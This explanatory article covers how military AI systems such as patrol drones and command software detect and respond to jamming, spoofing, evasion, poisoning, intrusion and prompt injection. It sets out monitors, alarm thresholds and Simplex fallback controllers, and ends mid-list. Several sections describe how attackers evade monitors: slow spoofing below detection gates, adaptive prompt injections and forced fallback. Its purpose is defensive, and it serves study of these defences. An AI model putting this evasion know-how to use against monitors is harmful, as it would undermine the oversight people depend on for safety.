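# Automated responses to attacks on military AI: switching models and reducing autonomy

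## What is an automated response to an attack on a military AI system?

An automated response is a change that a system's software makes to the system's behaviour when it detects signs of attack, without waiting for a human order. Armed forces use AI in drones and other weapons, in command software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets, and in defending their computer networks. An enemy has good reason to interfere with all of these. Often no person is close enough or quick enough to notice the interference and respond, so engineers program the response in advance. The software may hand control to a simpler program, switch to another AI model, reduce the system's autonomy, or ask a human to intervene.

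### One drone and the attacks on it

One example of a military AI system is a drone that patrols a supply road near a front line. An image classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures, sorts the objects its camera records into categories such as trucks, tanks and civilian cars. A satellite navigation receiver gives the drone its position, and a radio link carries video to an operator and commands back. The drone also carries one small munition, which it may release only at a target the operator has picked. A flight controller reads gyroscopes, accelerometers and a barometer and drives the motors, as Rout and Kumar (2025) describe in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, a survey of civilian off-the-shelf models. These sensors matter here because they need no outside signal.

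Jamming drowns out a radio signal. If the enemy jams the link between a drone and its operator, the operator loses the drone's video and the drone stops receiving commands. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, the drone loses its position. How serious this is depends on what the drone can do alone, and most drones in service can do very little. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write in *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, that most uncrewed systems fall out of the sky or drift off course once they lose the link.

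Spoofing replaces the true signal with a counterfeit, so the drone's receiver reports a false position and the drone flies to the wrong place. This is harder to detect than jamming, because a jammed receiver reports that it has no position, while a well-spoofed one appears to be working normally. Spoofing interfered with the mission of US Customs and Border Protection drones near the Mexican border, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026).

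An evasion attack targets the classifier rather than the radio or navigation. For example, the enemy covers a truck with a pattern that makes the classifier mislabel the truck or fail to detect it. In an older article for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks gave civilian examples. Small changes to an image made a classifier label a turtle as a rifle, and a few pieces of tape could send a self-driving car into the wrong lane. Such attacks take careful preparation. Danks argues that military designers, unlike civilian ones, can't hope they will be rare, because the enemy has the time and ability to prepare them and, in contested territory, has the most control over what the cameras record.

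In a poisoning attack, the attacker slips false examples into the training data long before the patrol, and the classifier learns the wrong pattern. Shaza Arif, writing in December 2025 in The Forge, a website of the Australian Department of Defence, gives the example of a sonar classifier that can no longer tell friendly ships from hostile ones. Every patrol drone with the poisoned classifier would have the same flaw. The drones would not change on the day the enemy exploited it, so a monitor that looks for sudden change would have little to detect.

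An intrusion gives the enemy access to the drone's software or the operator's ground station. Malware can then let the attacker steer the drone or steal its data, as *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026) notes. Automated responses are also at risk, because the intruder may reach the code that should detect the attack and react to it.

Command software that uses a language model has a weakness that the drone lacks, called prompt injection. The model takes in its instructions and its source material as one stream of text, so an enemy who plants a sentence in that material may get the model to follow it as an order. Ukraine's battle management system, Delta, takes in drone video, satellite images, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through chatbots, according to CSIS. If a language model summarised similar material for a headquarters, anyone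 able to submit a report could try to hide instructions in it. Getting the model to leave one armoured column out of the summary could be enough to mislead commanders.

### Monitor, trigger and response

Every automated response has a monitor and a trigger. The monitor measures something, such as the strength of the radio signal. The trigger, usually a threshold on that measurement, sets off the response. If another model, controller or behaviour then takes over, it is called the fallback.

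Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, give the loop a usable form under the names signal, trigger and action. They come from operations research, the mathematics of running supply chains, hospitals and power grids, and theirs is a design argument, with no test against a real attacker. In their scheme the reaction grows with the trouble:

1. When a signal crosses a hard threshold, the system narrows the set of actions it may take.
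2. When the breaches persist, it goes back to a conservative policy.
3. When the risk stays high, a human must authorise any commitment.

The system logs each step with its state, the trigger, the action and the reason, so that people can reconstruct afterwards what happened.

On the patrol drone, this might work as follows (the numbers are only for illustration). The monitor compares the satellite position with the position implied by the gyroscopes and accelerometers. If the two differ by more than 200 metres, the software withdraws permission to release the munition. If the gap remains a minute later, the drone stops using satellite navigation and flies a stored route on its internal sensors. After ten minutes, it does nothing but fly until the operator authorises further action. This last step has a weakness, because an enemy who also jams the radio can prevent the operator from giving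 that authorisation.

The 200-metre threshold is a choice, and any value has drawbacks. Dai and colleagues treat the threshold as a trade-off between missed detections, false alarms, delay and the workload of the people reviewing alarms. With a 20-metre threshold, the drone might disarm itself because of ordinary sensor drift, while a two-kilometre threshold could let an enemy lead it well away from the road before the automated response began.

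### Four families of response

The most basic response is to switch to a simpler controller. When the learned parts of the system look unreliable, a short program with few inputs takes over and flies the stored route or brings the drone home. Engineers can check such a program far more thoroughly than a neural network, and its few inputs give an attacker fewer ways to interfere. In Dai and colleagues' worked example, an automated supply chain in trouble returns to a textbook rule for reordering stock. The drone can do less under the simpler controller, since it no longer searches for anything while flying a stored route.

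A system can switch to another AI model to try to keep the capability under attack. If a painted pattern defeats the drone's classifier, a second classifier with different training, or one that works from an infrared camera, might not share the weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, argues for variety in general because a system built from one model family behaves predictably, which helps an attacker. Arif recommends varied sensors so that an attack on one channel does not disable the whole system. Different models may still share a weakness, however, since an attack made against one often fools others.

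An automated response can replace robots and human analysts as well as models. *DASH* (2025), a design for teams of ground robots, AI agents and human analysts, keeps five robots, three AI agents and alternate analysts on standby, and brings them in when it detects that a team member is compromised. A compromised robot gets a clean reinstallation of its software. The design assumes a downtime of 2 for a robot, 3 for an AI agent and 5 for a human, in its own units. The ordering, with people slowest to replace, is believable.

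Reducing autonomy leaves all the software in place but lets it do less without approval. The patrol drone keeps its classifier and continues to mark suspicious vehicles, but it now needs approval to leave its route and follow one. The survey of drone traffic management mentioned above proposes flight control that adjusts autonomy levels when it detects possible spoofing. The survey lists this as future research, which suggests the idea is still at an early stage.

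More human oversight means involving a person in a decision that the software was making alone, or involving someone more senior. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes that ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to a higher level of review, and that no model output should directly trigger the use of force. Evasion attacks that fool AI, such as making it classify a turtle as a rifle, rarely work on people. Danks recommends human involvement for this reason, but he also notes that intelligence systems process more data than people can look at, and that AI on the sensor itself may not keep the original image for anyone to check. The Forge article adds that a commander who puts a human back into the decision risks losing the speed that made the AI useful.

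Less autonomy and more human oversight often occur together, but either can happen without the other. A jammed drone can lock its munition with nobody watching, and an operator can start checking every frame while the drone keeps all its permissions. A response can also transfer control from the human to the machine. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) considers attacks on the human operator, such as delayed or falsified images in a headset, and proposes that the robot take control from the impaired person.

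### Semi-autonomous, human-supervised and autonomous weapons

Much of the debate takes its definitions from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update to the directive, but the definitions here come from the 2023 text.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The weapon may find and track potential targets, time the shot and steer onto the target by itself. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human intervention. The directive classes a human-supervised weapon, which it calls "operator-supervised", as a kind of autonomous weapon. It can fire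 without anyone's permission, but it is designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The patrol drone is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon, but only because of the permissions its owners gave it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a real example, the Altius drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission cycle by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator who supervises and can intervene, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator in practice makes the final decision on each engagement. So the same machine can fit more than one category, depending on what people allow it to do. Because software can change those permissions in mid-flight, an automated response can reduce a drone's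 autonomy.

An attack can also increase a system's autonomy. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets, but each drone could adjust its flight path even after it lost the radio signal. A patrol drone that responds to jamming by continuing alone gains autonomy in practice, at a time when nobody can correct it. If its software also let it choose a target in that state, jamming would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

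### Failing safe and staying operational

A machine fails safe if it enters a harmless state when something goes wrong, as when a factory robot freezes or a lift stops at the nearest floor. It stays operational if it keeps working with reduced capability. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, argues that stopping suits many civilian machines but is often a poor fit for defence, because inaction can itself be a mission failure. Civilian engineers face the same problem with crewed aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air.

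If the patrol drone responds to an attack by landing, the enemy may pick it up and get whatever is in its memory. If it hovers, it is an easy target until the battery runs out. If it flies home, it harms no one directly, but the road goes unwatched and the drivers who relied on it may not know that. Stopping can be more dangerous for defensive weapons. Some human-supervised systems protect ships and bases against salvos that arrive too fast for a person to handle one by one, and if such a system shuts down on suspicion of a cyber-attack, the crew is exposed during the salvo. The Department of Defense's definition of failure accounts for this. It includes the effects of jamming, spoofing, decoys and cyber-attack, and it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, expressly ruling out never engaging as a solution.

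Continuing to operate is also risky, because a spoofed drone that continues its patrol may be over the wrong village. But the system can respond differently for each function. The drone can stay operational by flying and filming while its munition fails safe by staying locked. Sofia and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach in which the system adjusts its limits on acceptable risk while it operates, and they want engineers to design this into the architecture from the start. They acknowledge that the civilian methods they would build on still need validation under genuinely adversarial conditions.

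### The enemy chooses the moment

Most fallbacks are designed to handle faults, which aren't timed to do harm, but an attacker can choose when to trigger a fallback. Suppose ordinary interference cuts a drone's radio link on one patrol in 200, and the drone responds by flying home. The unit loses half a per cent of its patrols and hardly notices. Now suppose the enemy needs the road unwatched for an hour to move a column across it. If the enemy jams the link for that hour, the drone flies home as designed, and the unit loses the patrol that could have seen the column.

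The mathematics in *Assured Autonomy* makes the difference exact. Let θ be the rule the system follows, x the disturbances it meets and C(θ, x) the resulting loss. A designer who worries about random faults looks for the θ that gives

min over θ of E[C(θ, x)], with x drawn from P₀,

where E is the average and P₀ is the pattern of disturbances in past data. A designer who has an opponent looks instead for

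min over θ of max over P of E[C(θ, x)], with x drawn from P,

where the opponent picks P, the pattern of disturbances, from a set of plausible departures from P₀. Flying home whenever the link drops does well on the average and can do badly against the opponent. The second formula is surely the right one for war, but somebody still has to decide which departures count as plausible, and an enemy is under no obligation to stay inside that set.

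Backups also protect less well against deliberate attacks than against accidental failures. If a classifier and its replacement each fail on one patrol in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same patrol once in a million patrols. That estimate no longer holds if an enemy prepares one attack that defeats both, because the failures are then no longer independent.

The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* sets a design requirement that an adversary should not be able to trigger a transfer of control in order to remove the human and then exploit the weaker fallback. Forced fallback, in which an enemy deliberately triggers a response because the fallback is to its advantage, is thus a known danger. The survey lists a transfer of control that would resist it among the open gaps in defence.

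## How does a system decide that it is under attack?

A monitor can only measure symptoms. If a drone's satellite position disagrees with its gyroscopes, the cause may be spoofing, a failing sensor or a strong gust of wind. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues, 2018), a US Army-sponsored paper, stresses that a robot can often behave anomalously without failing. For attacks less obvious than jamming, engineers have to find a measurement that the attack disturbs and decide how large a disturbance justifies a response.

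### Comparing readings with a prediction

Most methods for detecting satellite navigation spoofing rely on the same comparison as the patrol drone's monitor, between the satellite reading and an estimate from internal sensors, according to *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025). The work falls to the navigation filter, the program that combines a drone's sensors into one position estimate:

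1. The filter predicts the drone's present position from its last estimate and the movements its internal sensors have measured since.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the position the receiver reports. The difference is the residual, r.
3. It compares the residual with the error it expects in normal flight, using a test ratio T = r² / (G²S).

Here S is the expected variance of the residual, and G is the gate, the number of standard deviations the filter allows. When T exceeds 1, the filter treats the satellite reading as abnormal. Suppose the residual normally has a standard deviation of 2 metres, so S = 4, and an engineer sets G to 5. A jump of 12 metres gives T = 144/100 = 1.44, and the filter rejects the reading. A jump of 6 metres gives T = 0.36, and the filter accepts it.

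The chi-squared test does the same for several measurements at once. It computes rᵀS⁻¹r, where r is now a list of residuals and S is a matrix of their expected variances and correlations. If the sensor noise follows a bell curve, this number follows a known distribution, so an engineer can look up the threshold that ordinary noise exceeds only 1% of the time.

Both tests judge each reading alone, so a patient spoofer can stay below the threshold indefinitely. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses instead:

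Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + |rₜ| − b), with an alarm when Cₜ > h.

The allowance b is slightly larger than the usual residual, so in normal flight the sum keeps falling back to zero. With b at 2 metres and h at 20, a spoofer who holds the residual at 3 metres stays well below the 10-metre gate but adds 1 metre to the sum at each reading, so the alarm goes off after 21 readings. A spoofer who keeps the residual below 2 metres still goes undetected.

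Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, tested slow spoofing of satellite navigation (GNSS) in a flight simulator. They shifted the drones' reported positions by between 2 and 20 centimetres a second, and the autopilot's built-in gate never triggered. A separate monitor that analysed the sequence of residuals caught all 20 attacks at every speed tested, but it also raised a false alarm in one of ten clean runs, and it ran on recorded data rather than in flight. Learned detectors may do better than CUSUM. In *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025), a method that combines residuals with machine learning outperformed CUSUM on most measures.

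Park and Yoo point out that even a correct alarm does not recover the drone's true position. Some fallbacks need that position. Residuals also do not protect the image classifier, because a pattern painted on a truck can fool the classifier without changing how the drone flies.

### Cross-checking independent sensors

A residual test compares a sensor's reading with the value predicted by a model of the drone's motion. A cross-check compares readings from two sensors, such as height from satellite navigation and height from a barometer. Drones in a swarm can also check one another by comparing the positions they report with the distances they measure between them by radio. If an enemy spoofs one drone, its reported position no longer matches those distances.

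If the enemy shifts every drone by the same amount, however, the formation still fits because the distances between the drones stay the same. Park and Yoo reproduced a published swarm detector of this kind, and it flagged the common shift only 1.7% of the time, less than its 5% false-alarm rate.

To detect a common shift, the swarm needs some outside reference, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. References drift too, and the drift sets a limit on what the swarm can detect. Suppose the reference drifts at a rate γ over a flight of length T. Its error can reach γT with no attack at all, so the alarm threshold must be at least that high. If an attack starts at time tₛ and moves the swarm at speed v in the direction of the drift, the drift hides part of it, and the visible discrepancy at the end is v(T − tₛ) − γT. That exceeds the threshold only when

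v > 2γ / (1 − tₛ/T).

The limit is about 2.7 centimetres a second for a drift of 1 centimetre a second and an attack that begins a quarter of the way through the flight. Sensor noise raised the limit by 1.3 centimetres a second in the simulations. At just under 4 centimetres a second, an enemy could move the swarm nearly 18 metres in seven and a half minutes.

A second paper by Park and Yoo, *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026), describes how a swarm can detect false positioning signals by the distance to their source. Real satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, while a spoofer's transmitters may be only 5. A signal from a nearby transmitter reaches the edge of a formation slightly late. The extra distance it travels is q²/2d for a drone q metres from the centre and a transmitter d metres away. With a transmitter 5 kilometres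 away, that is 20 centimetres at the edge of a swarm 90 metres wide. In simulations, 16 drones detected the attack in 13–60% of ten-second windows in straight flight, and in every window during a turn if they had precise receivers. An earlier countermeasure detected it in at most 5% of windows.

Cross-checks work only if the sources are independent. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in safety guidance for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, warn that a monitor and the sensor it checks can fail together when they rely on similar input data. For instance, two instruments that get their time from the same satellite signal may still agree when an enemy spoofs that signal.

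### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreement among models

Monitors for image classifiers can't use the laws of physics to predict what a tank should look like, but they can measure, for example, how far an image lies from the training data. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) uses a detector that turns each image into a list of numerical features, groups the training images into clusters, and measures how far a new image lies from those clusters. The distance is adjusted for how widely the training images vary in each direction, much as the chi-squared test allows for ordinary noise. The system treats distant images as out of distribution and passes them to models hardened against attack.

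The method depends on altered images looking unfamiliar to the detector, and earlier research suggests most do. But smoke, snow or a new type of vehicle can also look unfamiliar. Attacks on a poisoned classifier can look familiar, because the images that exploit its flaw may closely resemble the false examples in its training data.

Another check is to alter an image slightly several times and count how often the classifier's answer stays the same. An answer that changes easily deserves less confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that an unfamiliar image can still produce a stable wrong answer, so they recommend combining this check with others.

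A second model can also check the first. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the original classifier unchanged and train a separate verifier. If the classifier labels an image "truck", the monitor checks the probability the verifier assigns to "truck" and rejects the image if it is too low. They set the threshold to reject about 5% of clean images. A second model trained on clean data might also expose poisoning in the first. This method won't help when both models make the same mistake.

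Language models can also act as monitors by reading a document and reporting whether it contains a prompt injection. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on web pages in three text formats. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of injections in its best format and 87.7% when an alarm in any of the three counted, though counting any alarm also lets in the false alarms from all three. The paper also found that recognising an injection does not stop a model from obeying it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page in a separate test. A command system should therefore block flagged material before it reaches the model that writes the summary.

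### Intrusion alerts

On a military network, intrusion detection software compares files and traffic with the signatures of known attacks, or with a profile of normal use. Signatures catch familiar malware but miss new attacks. A profile can reveal a new attack, but it may also flag a headquarters that has just moved and is using its network differently. Neither works well against an intruder who uses a stolen password and behaves like its owner.

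### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

Suppose attacks occur in 1 of every 1,000 time windows. A monitor detects 95% of them and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal windows. In 100,000 windows there will be 100 attacks, of which the monitor detects 95. The other 99,900 windows produce 999 false alarms. So there are 1,094 alarms, and the probability that any one of them is real is

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%.

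With ten-second windows and a 1% false-alarm rate, a system that runs all day would produce about 86 false alarms, which is a burden for whoever has to check them. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. For example, if about one window in 1,000 contains an attack, raising detection from 95% to 100% increases the share of alarms that are real only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% increases it to 49%.

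The frequency of attacks matters just as much. Near a front line where the enemy attacks in 1 window out of 20, 83% of the original monitor's alarms would be real. The same alarm should therefore be given more weight when there is intelligence of a spoofing unit nearby.

The same problem appears in real data. To build their benchmark, Chen and colleagues started with about 1.1 million web pages that automatic filters had already marked as suspicious or selected for closer inspection. Only 5.3% contained an injection. The best general-purpose model in their detection test, GPT-6 Astra, caught about 97% of injections in one page format and wrongly flagged 14% of clean pages. If 5.3% of pages contained an injection, only about 27% of its alarms would be real.

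### When should the system respond?

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a response, if the response is cheap. Let p be the probability of an attack given all the evidence. L_false is the loss from responding needlessly, and L_miss is the loss from not responding to a real attack. If the system responds, its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_false. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × L_miss. It should respond when

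p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_false,

which rearranges to

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss).

L_miss should include only the damage that the response would have prevented. Landing the drone, for example, does nothing about data that an intruder has already copied.

Extra logging uses a little storage and may later show how an attack worked. If L_false is 1 and L_miss is 199, the threshold is 0.5%, so a single alarm at 8.7% justifies the extra logging. Needlessly withdrawing a ship's defensive gun from service could leave the crew exposed to incoming missiles, while a compromised gun left in service could fire at the wrong target. If those losses are 300 and 200, the threshold is 60%, so a single alarm does not justify withdrawing the gun.

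The threshold depends on what the weapon is for. The patrol drone rarely needs its munition, so locking it by mistake might do 5 units of harm, compared with a possible 95 from leaving it unlocked during an attack. That puts the threshold at 5%, which a single alarm is enough to reach.

*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) similarly uses expected cost to decide how sensitive a detector should be. In war, the inputs to this calculation are mostly guesses, because there is no long record of attacks on a new weapon and the enemy can suddenly change how often it attacks.

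### Waiting for confirmation

A second alarm greatly strengthens the evidence if its errors are independent of the first alarm's. In the example, an alarm is 95 times as likely during an attack as in normal operation, so each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 95, starting from 1 to 999. One alarm raises the probability to 8.7%, and a second raises it to 90%, which is enough to withdraw even the ship's gun.

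Errors in consecutive readings are often not independent, though. Gupta and colleagues give the example of water splashing on a laser sensor and spoiling its readings for several seconds. A second alarm from the same sensor adds very little evidence, whereas one from a different type of sensor would add much more.

Confirmation also takes time. With ten-second windows, a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels another 200 metres before the second result arrives. Requiring two alarms in a row lowers detection from 95% to about 90%. Some attacks are over before any confirmation is possible, since an evasion attack may need to fool the classifier only once. Gupta and colleagues suggest measuring how long or how often a robot stays in a risky state before triggering an emergency stop, but warn that filtering alarms can suppress a true alarm that occurs only once.

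*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for computer networks, where acting on every alarm costs too much and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. A weapon can combine the two approaches by starting extra logging at the first alarm and making more disruptive changes only after confirmation. The graduated scheme from Dai and colleagues in the previous section works similarly.

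### How do monitors fare against attackers who know them?

The 95% detection rate in the example assumes that the enemy has not designed the attack around the monitor. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting altered images, and all ten failed against attacks designed to beat them. One method caught 98.5% of attacks on images of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. An attack designed to beat that method succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger. On colour photographs, this method and a similar one needed a 40% false-alarm rate to catch 70% of attacks, even when the attacker did not know about them.

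*Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023) describes a similar attack on a simulated drone that was following a ground vehicle. The attacker could read and alter both the camera images and the other sensor data, and kept the two consistent with each other and with the physics of flight. The drone went up to 3 metres off course before it lost sight of the vehicle. A chi-squared detector and a learned one, both set to a 1% false-alarm rate, raised alarms about 1% of the time during the attack. An alarm at that rate is no evidence of an attack, so in the earlier example the probability of an attack after an alarm would stay at 0.1%.

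Cross-checking helped when the attacker could falsify only the images. In one set of such tests, the chi-squared detector caught 79% of 0.4-metre deviations and all 0.6-metre deviations. Detection also improved when the false data began with a larger error, rising to 26% for the chi-squared detector and 55% for the learned one in the vehicle-following task.

Detectors for language models have done no better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on 12 published defences, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Four were separate detectors. The attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. The attacker received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which an enemy who plants text in a battlefield report would rarely get. But not knowing how a defence works may not hinder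 an attacker much. Another of the defences runs the model twice and compares its actions. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% of the time when the attacker did. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, but limited.

Chen and colleagues found a similar gap when they attacked the AI agents themselves rather than the detectors. Injections copied unchanged from real web pages succeeded on 0.5–4% of tasks. Injections revised in response to the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task, succeeded on 31–95%, depending on the model.

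The verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained is a modest improvement. Attacks aimed at it escaped detection 51–57% of the time, compared with 97–100% for attacks aimed at standard detectors, including one based on distance from the training data. Most of the gain came from training the verifier on attacks designed to fool it. Under a different type of attack, about 95% escaped on two of the three image collections and 38% on the third. Even taking the better results, if 1 in 1,000 images were an attack, a monitor that caught 40% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate would be right in fewer than 1% of its alarms.

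Some defences held up better by limiting what the attacker could do. Many attacks require repeated attempts, which a monitor can look for. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), an attack designed to evade such a monitor succeeded only by adding so much noise to the images that, according to the paper, it defeated its own purpose. Monitoring protects a model that the enemy has to reach over a network, but an enemy who has captured a drone can practise on its classifier unnoticed.

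In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked the model's answers for secrets before release, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works well when its programmers can specify in advance what information to look for. It would be little help with a summary that omits an armoured column, because the summary contains nothing forbidden.

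Physics can also limit an attacker's ability to evade detection. Park and Yoo let a simulated attacker adjust its transmitters to evade their signal-timing test, but this reduced the telltale delay by at most 1.8%. To escape detection, the attacker had to move the transmitters farther away, and the distance required grows with the square of the swarm's width.

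## When can a simpler controller safely take over?

A monitor that looks for signs of attack can miss an attack designed to evade it, so a system can also watch for consequences. If a drone is about to enter a situation it can't get out of, it should change course, whether the cause is a poisoned network, an intruder or an ordinary bug. In the Simplex architecture, a simple, verified controller takes over just before the system reaches a state from which that controller could no longer rescue it. This has a good record of keeping machines from crashing, but it depends on accurate sensors and helps little when the task is to recognise a target.

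### The parts of the Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues proposed Simplex in 1994 as a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. It has these parts:

- The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. It may be a neural network, complicated software or a human pilot.
- The baseline controller does much less, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in time.
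- The decision module, which engineers also verify, checks what the advanced controller is about to do and either allows it or switches to the baseline.

Simplex is one form of runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes another, which changes the advanced controller's command only as much as safety requires. With this method, a drone heading for a wall would brake gradually instead of suddenly at full power. The gradual method needs more computation and is harder to verify than a plain switch to a planned manoeuvre.

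In both forms, the safety check does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace a neural network without repeating the safety proof. The decision module can also block a dangerous command without knowing that an attack on the network caused it. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the extra software and hardware can fail and give attackers more to target. They advise using a simple controller alone if it can do the whole job.

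### The recoverable set

A system that has not crashed yet may already be unable to avoid crashing. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The decision module therefore needs a description of the recoverable set, the states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it precisely. Let s be the state of the system, such as its position and speed, and let f(s, u) be its state one time step later if it carries out command u. The baseline controller's command in state s is β(s), and U is the set of unsafe states, such as collisions. The recoverable set R is the largest set that meets two conditions:

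R contains no state in U, and

if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

Once the baseline controller takes over inside R, the second condition keeps the system in R at every later step. Because R contains no unsafe states, the system stays safe indefinitely. If the advanced controller proposes command a, the decision module should switch to the baseline when

f(s, a) is not in R.

The check looks one step ahead because the baseline can guarantee nothing once the system has left R.

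R is hard to find exactly when the machine is complicated, so engineers can calculate a smaller, more conservative set in advance. Or the decision module can simulate the baseline's manoeuvre during operation and check that it ends in a safe state. A drone with rotors might end in a hover, while a fixed-wing drone, which can't stop in the air, might fly in a circle.

### A drone approaching a boundary

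Suppose the patrol drone has rotors and must not cross a line on the map, because air defences beyond it fire at anything that flies. The drone is heading straight for the line at speed v. Its baseline controller needs a reaction time τ, then brakes at a constant rate a and hovers. The distance it needs is

d = vτ + v²/2a.

At 20 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the drone travels 4 metres before it starts braking and 40 metres while braking. The decision module must therefore switch at least 44 metres from the line. At 10 metres a second, the drone needs only 12 metres to stop, so the advanced controller can fly close to the line if it flies slowly.

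The drone has to measure or assume every number in this calculation. If a tailwind reduces its braking to 4 metres per second squared, it needs 54 metres to stop and overshoots the line by 10 metres. Engineers can allow for such errors with a safety margin.

Spoofing can cause a much larger error. Suppose counterfeit signals make the drone appear 60 metres farther from the line than it is. The decision module switches to the baseline when the estimated distance falls to 44 metres, but by then the drone is 16 metres past the line. The baseline brakes, and the drone stops 60 metres past the line. All the software has worked correctly, but the proof holds only if the estimated position is correct.

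A margin restores the guarantee for position errors no larger than the margin, so it should cover the largest shift the drone's monitor could miss. To cover the 18-metre shift that Park and Yoo's slow spoofer could cause undetected, the drone would have to start braking 62 metres from the line. If that spoofer went unnoticed for an hour, the shift would be about 140 metres, and a margin that wide could keep the drone away from much of a road near the line.

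Using a different sensor for the safety check can help. A laser rangefinder measures the distance to a wall directly, so satellite spoofing does not affect it. But it can't measure the distance to a boundary that exists only on a map.

### Switching back

In the original Simplex design, the baseline controller stayed in control until a person re-enabled the advanced controller. Under that rule, one brief disturbance could end the patrol drone's mission. If the advanced controller resumes too early, however, the system may switch back and forth repeatedly.

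Phan and colleagues avoid this by making the condition for returning stricter than the condition for leaving. Their simulated rover had a top speed of 0.8 metres a second. At that speed, the baseline controller took over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres, and the advanced controller regained control only when every obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. In other simulations, the decision module predicted what the advanced controller would do over the next several steps, and returned control only if none of those steps would trigger another switch.

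These rules suit a passing disturbance, such as a gust of wind, better than an intrusion, because a drone can hover safely while an intruder is still in its advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues note that some systems switch back only after a person has assessed the problem or after a supervised restart. This seems better when there is any sign of malware, though it requires a working link to the operator.

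Neural Simplex also retrains the advanced controller, a neural network, to correct it. While the baseline is in charge, the network keeps generating commands, but the rover does not carry them out. A simulation predicts where each command would have led, and training penalises those that would have left the recoverable set. The baseline took over in 456 of the rover's 10,000 runs through a field of obstacles. Phan and colleagues also tested the network without the baseline, using the same 1,000 starting points before and after retraining. The number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

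They also found that a network does not learn to avoid mistakes if something else always corrects them. In a simulated balancing task, they trained some networks on the baseline's corrections instead of the networks' own bad commands. Those networks output an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own bad commands output none.

The simulations had no attacker and assumed the controllers knew the full state of the system. In combat, an enemy might be falsifying the sensor readings when the baseline takes over. Retraining could then make matters worse, because the network would learn from false data, much as in a poisoning attack.

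### Doing without a verified baseline

Verifying a baseline controller can be difficult, especially for a group of aircraft that must avoid one another. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement by checking each escape plan just before the system needs it. At every time step:

1. The advanced controller proposes the next command.
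2. The baseline controller, which may itself be an unverified neural network, adds a series of commands intended to bring the system to safety afterwards.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence keeps the system safe permanently, the module stores it and carries out its first command.
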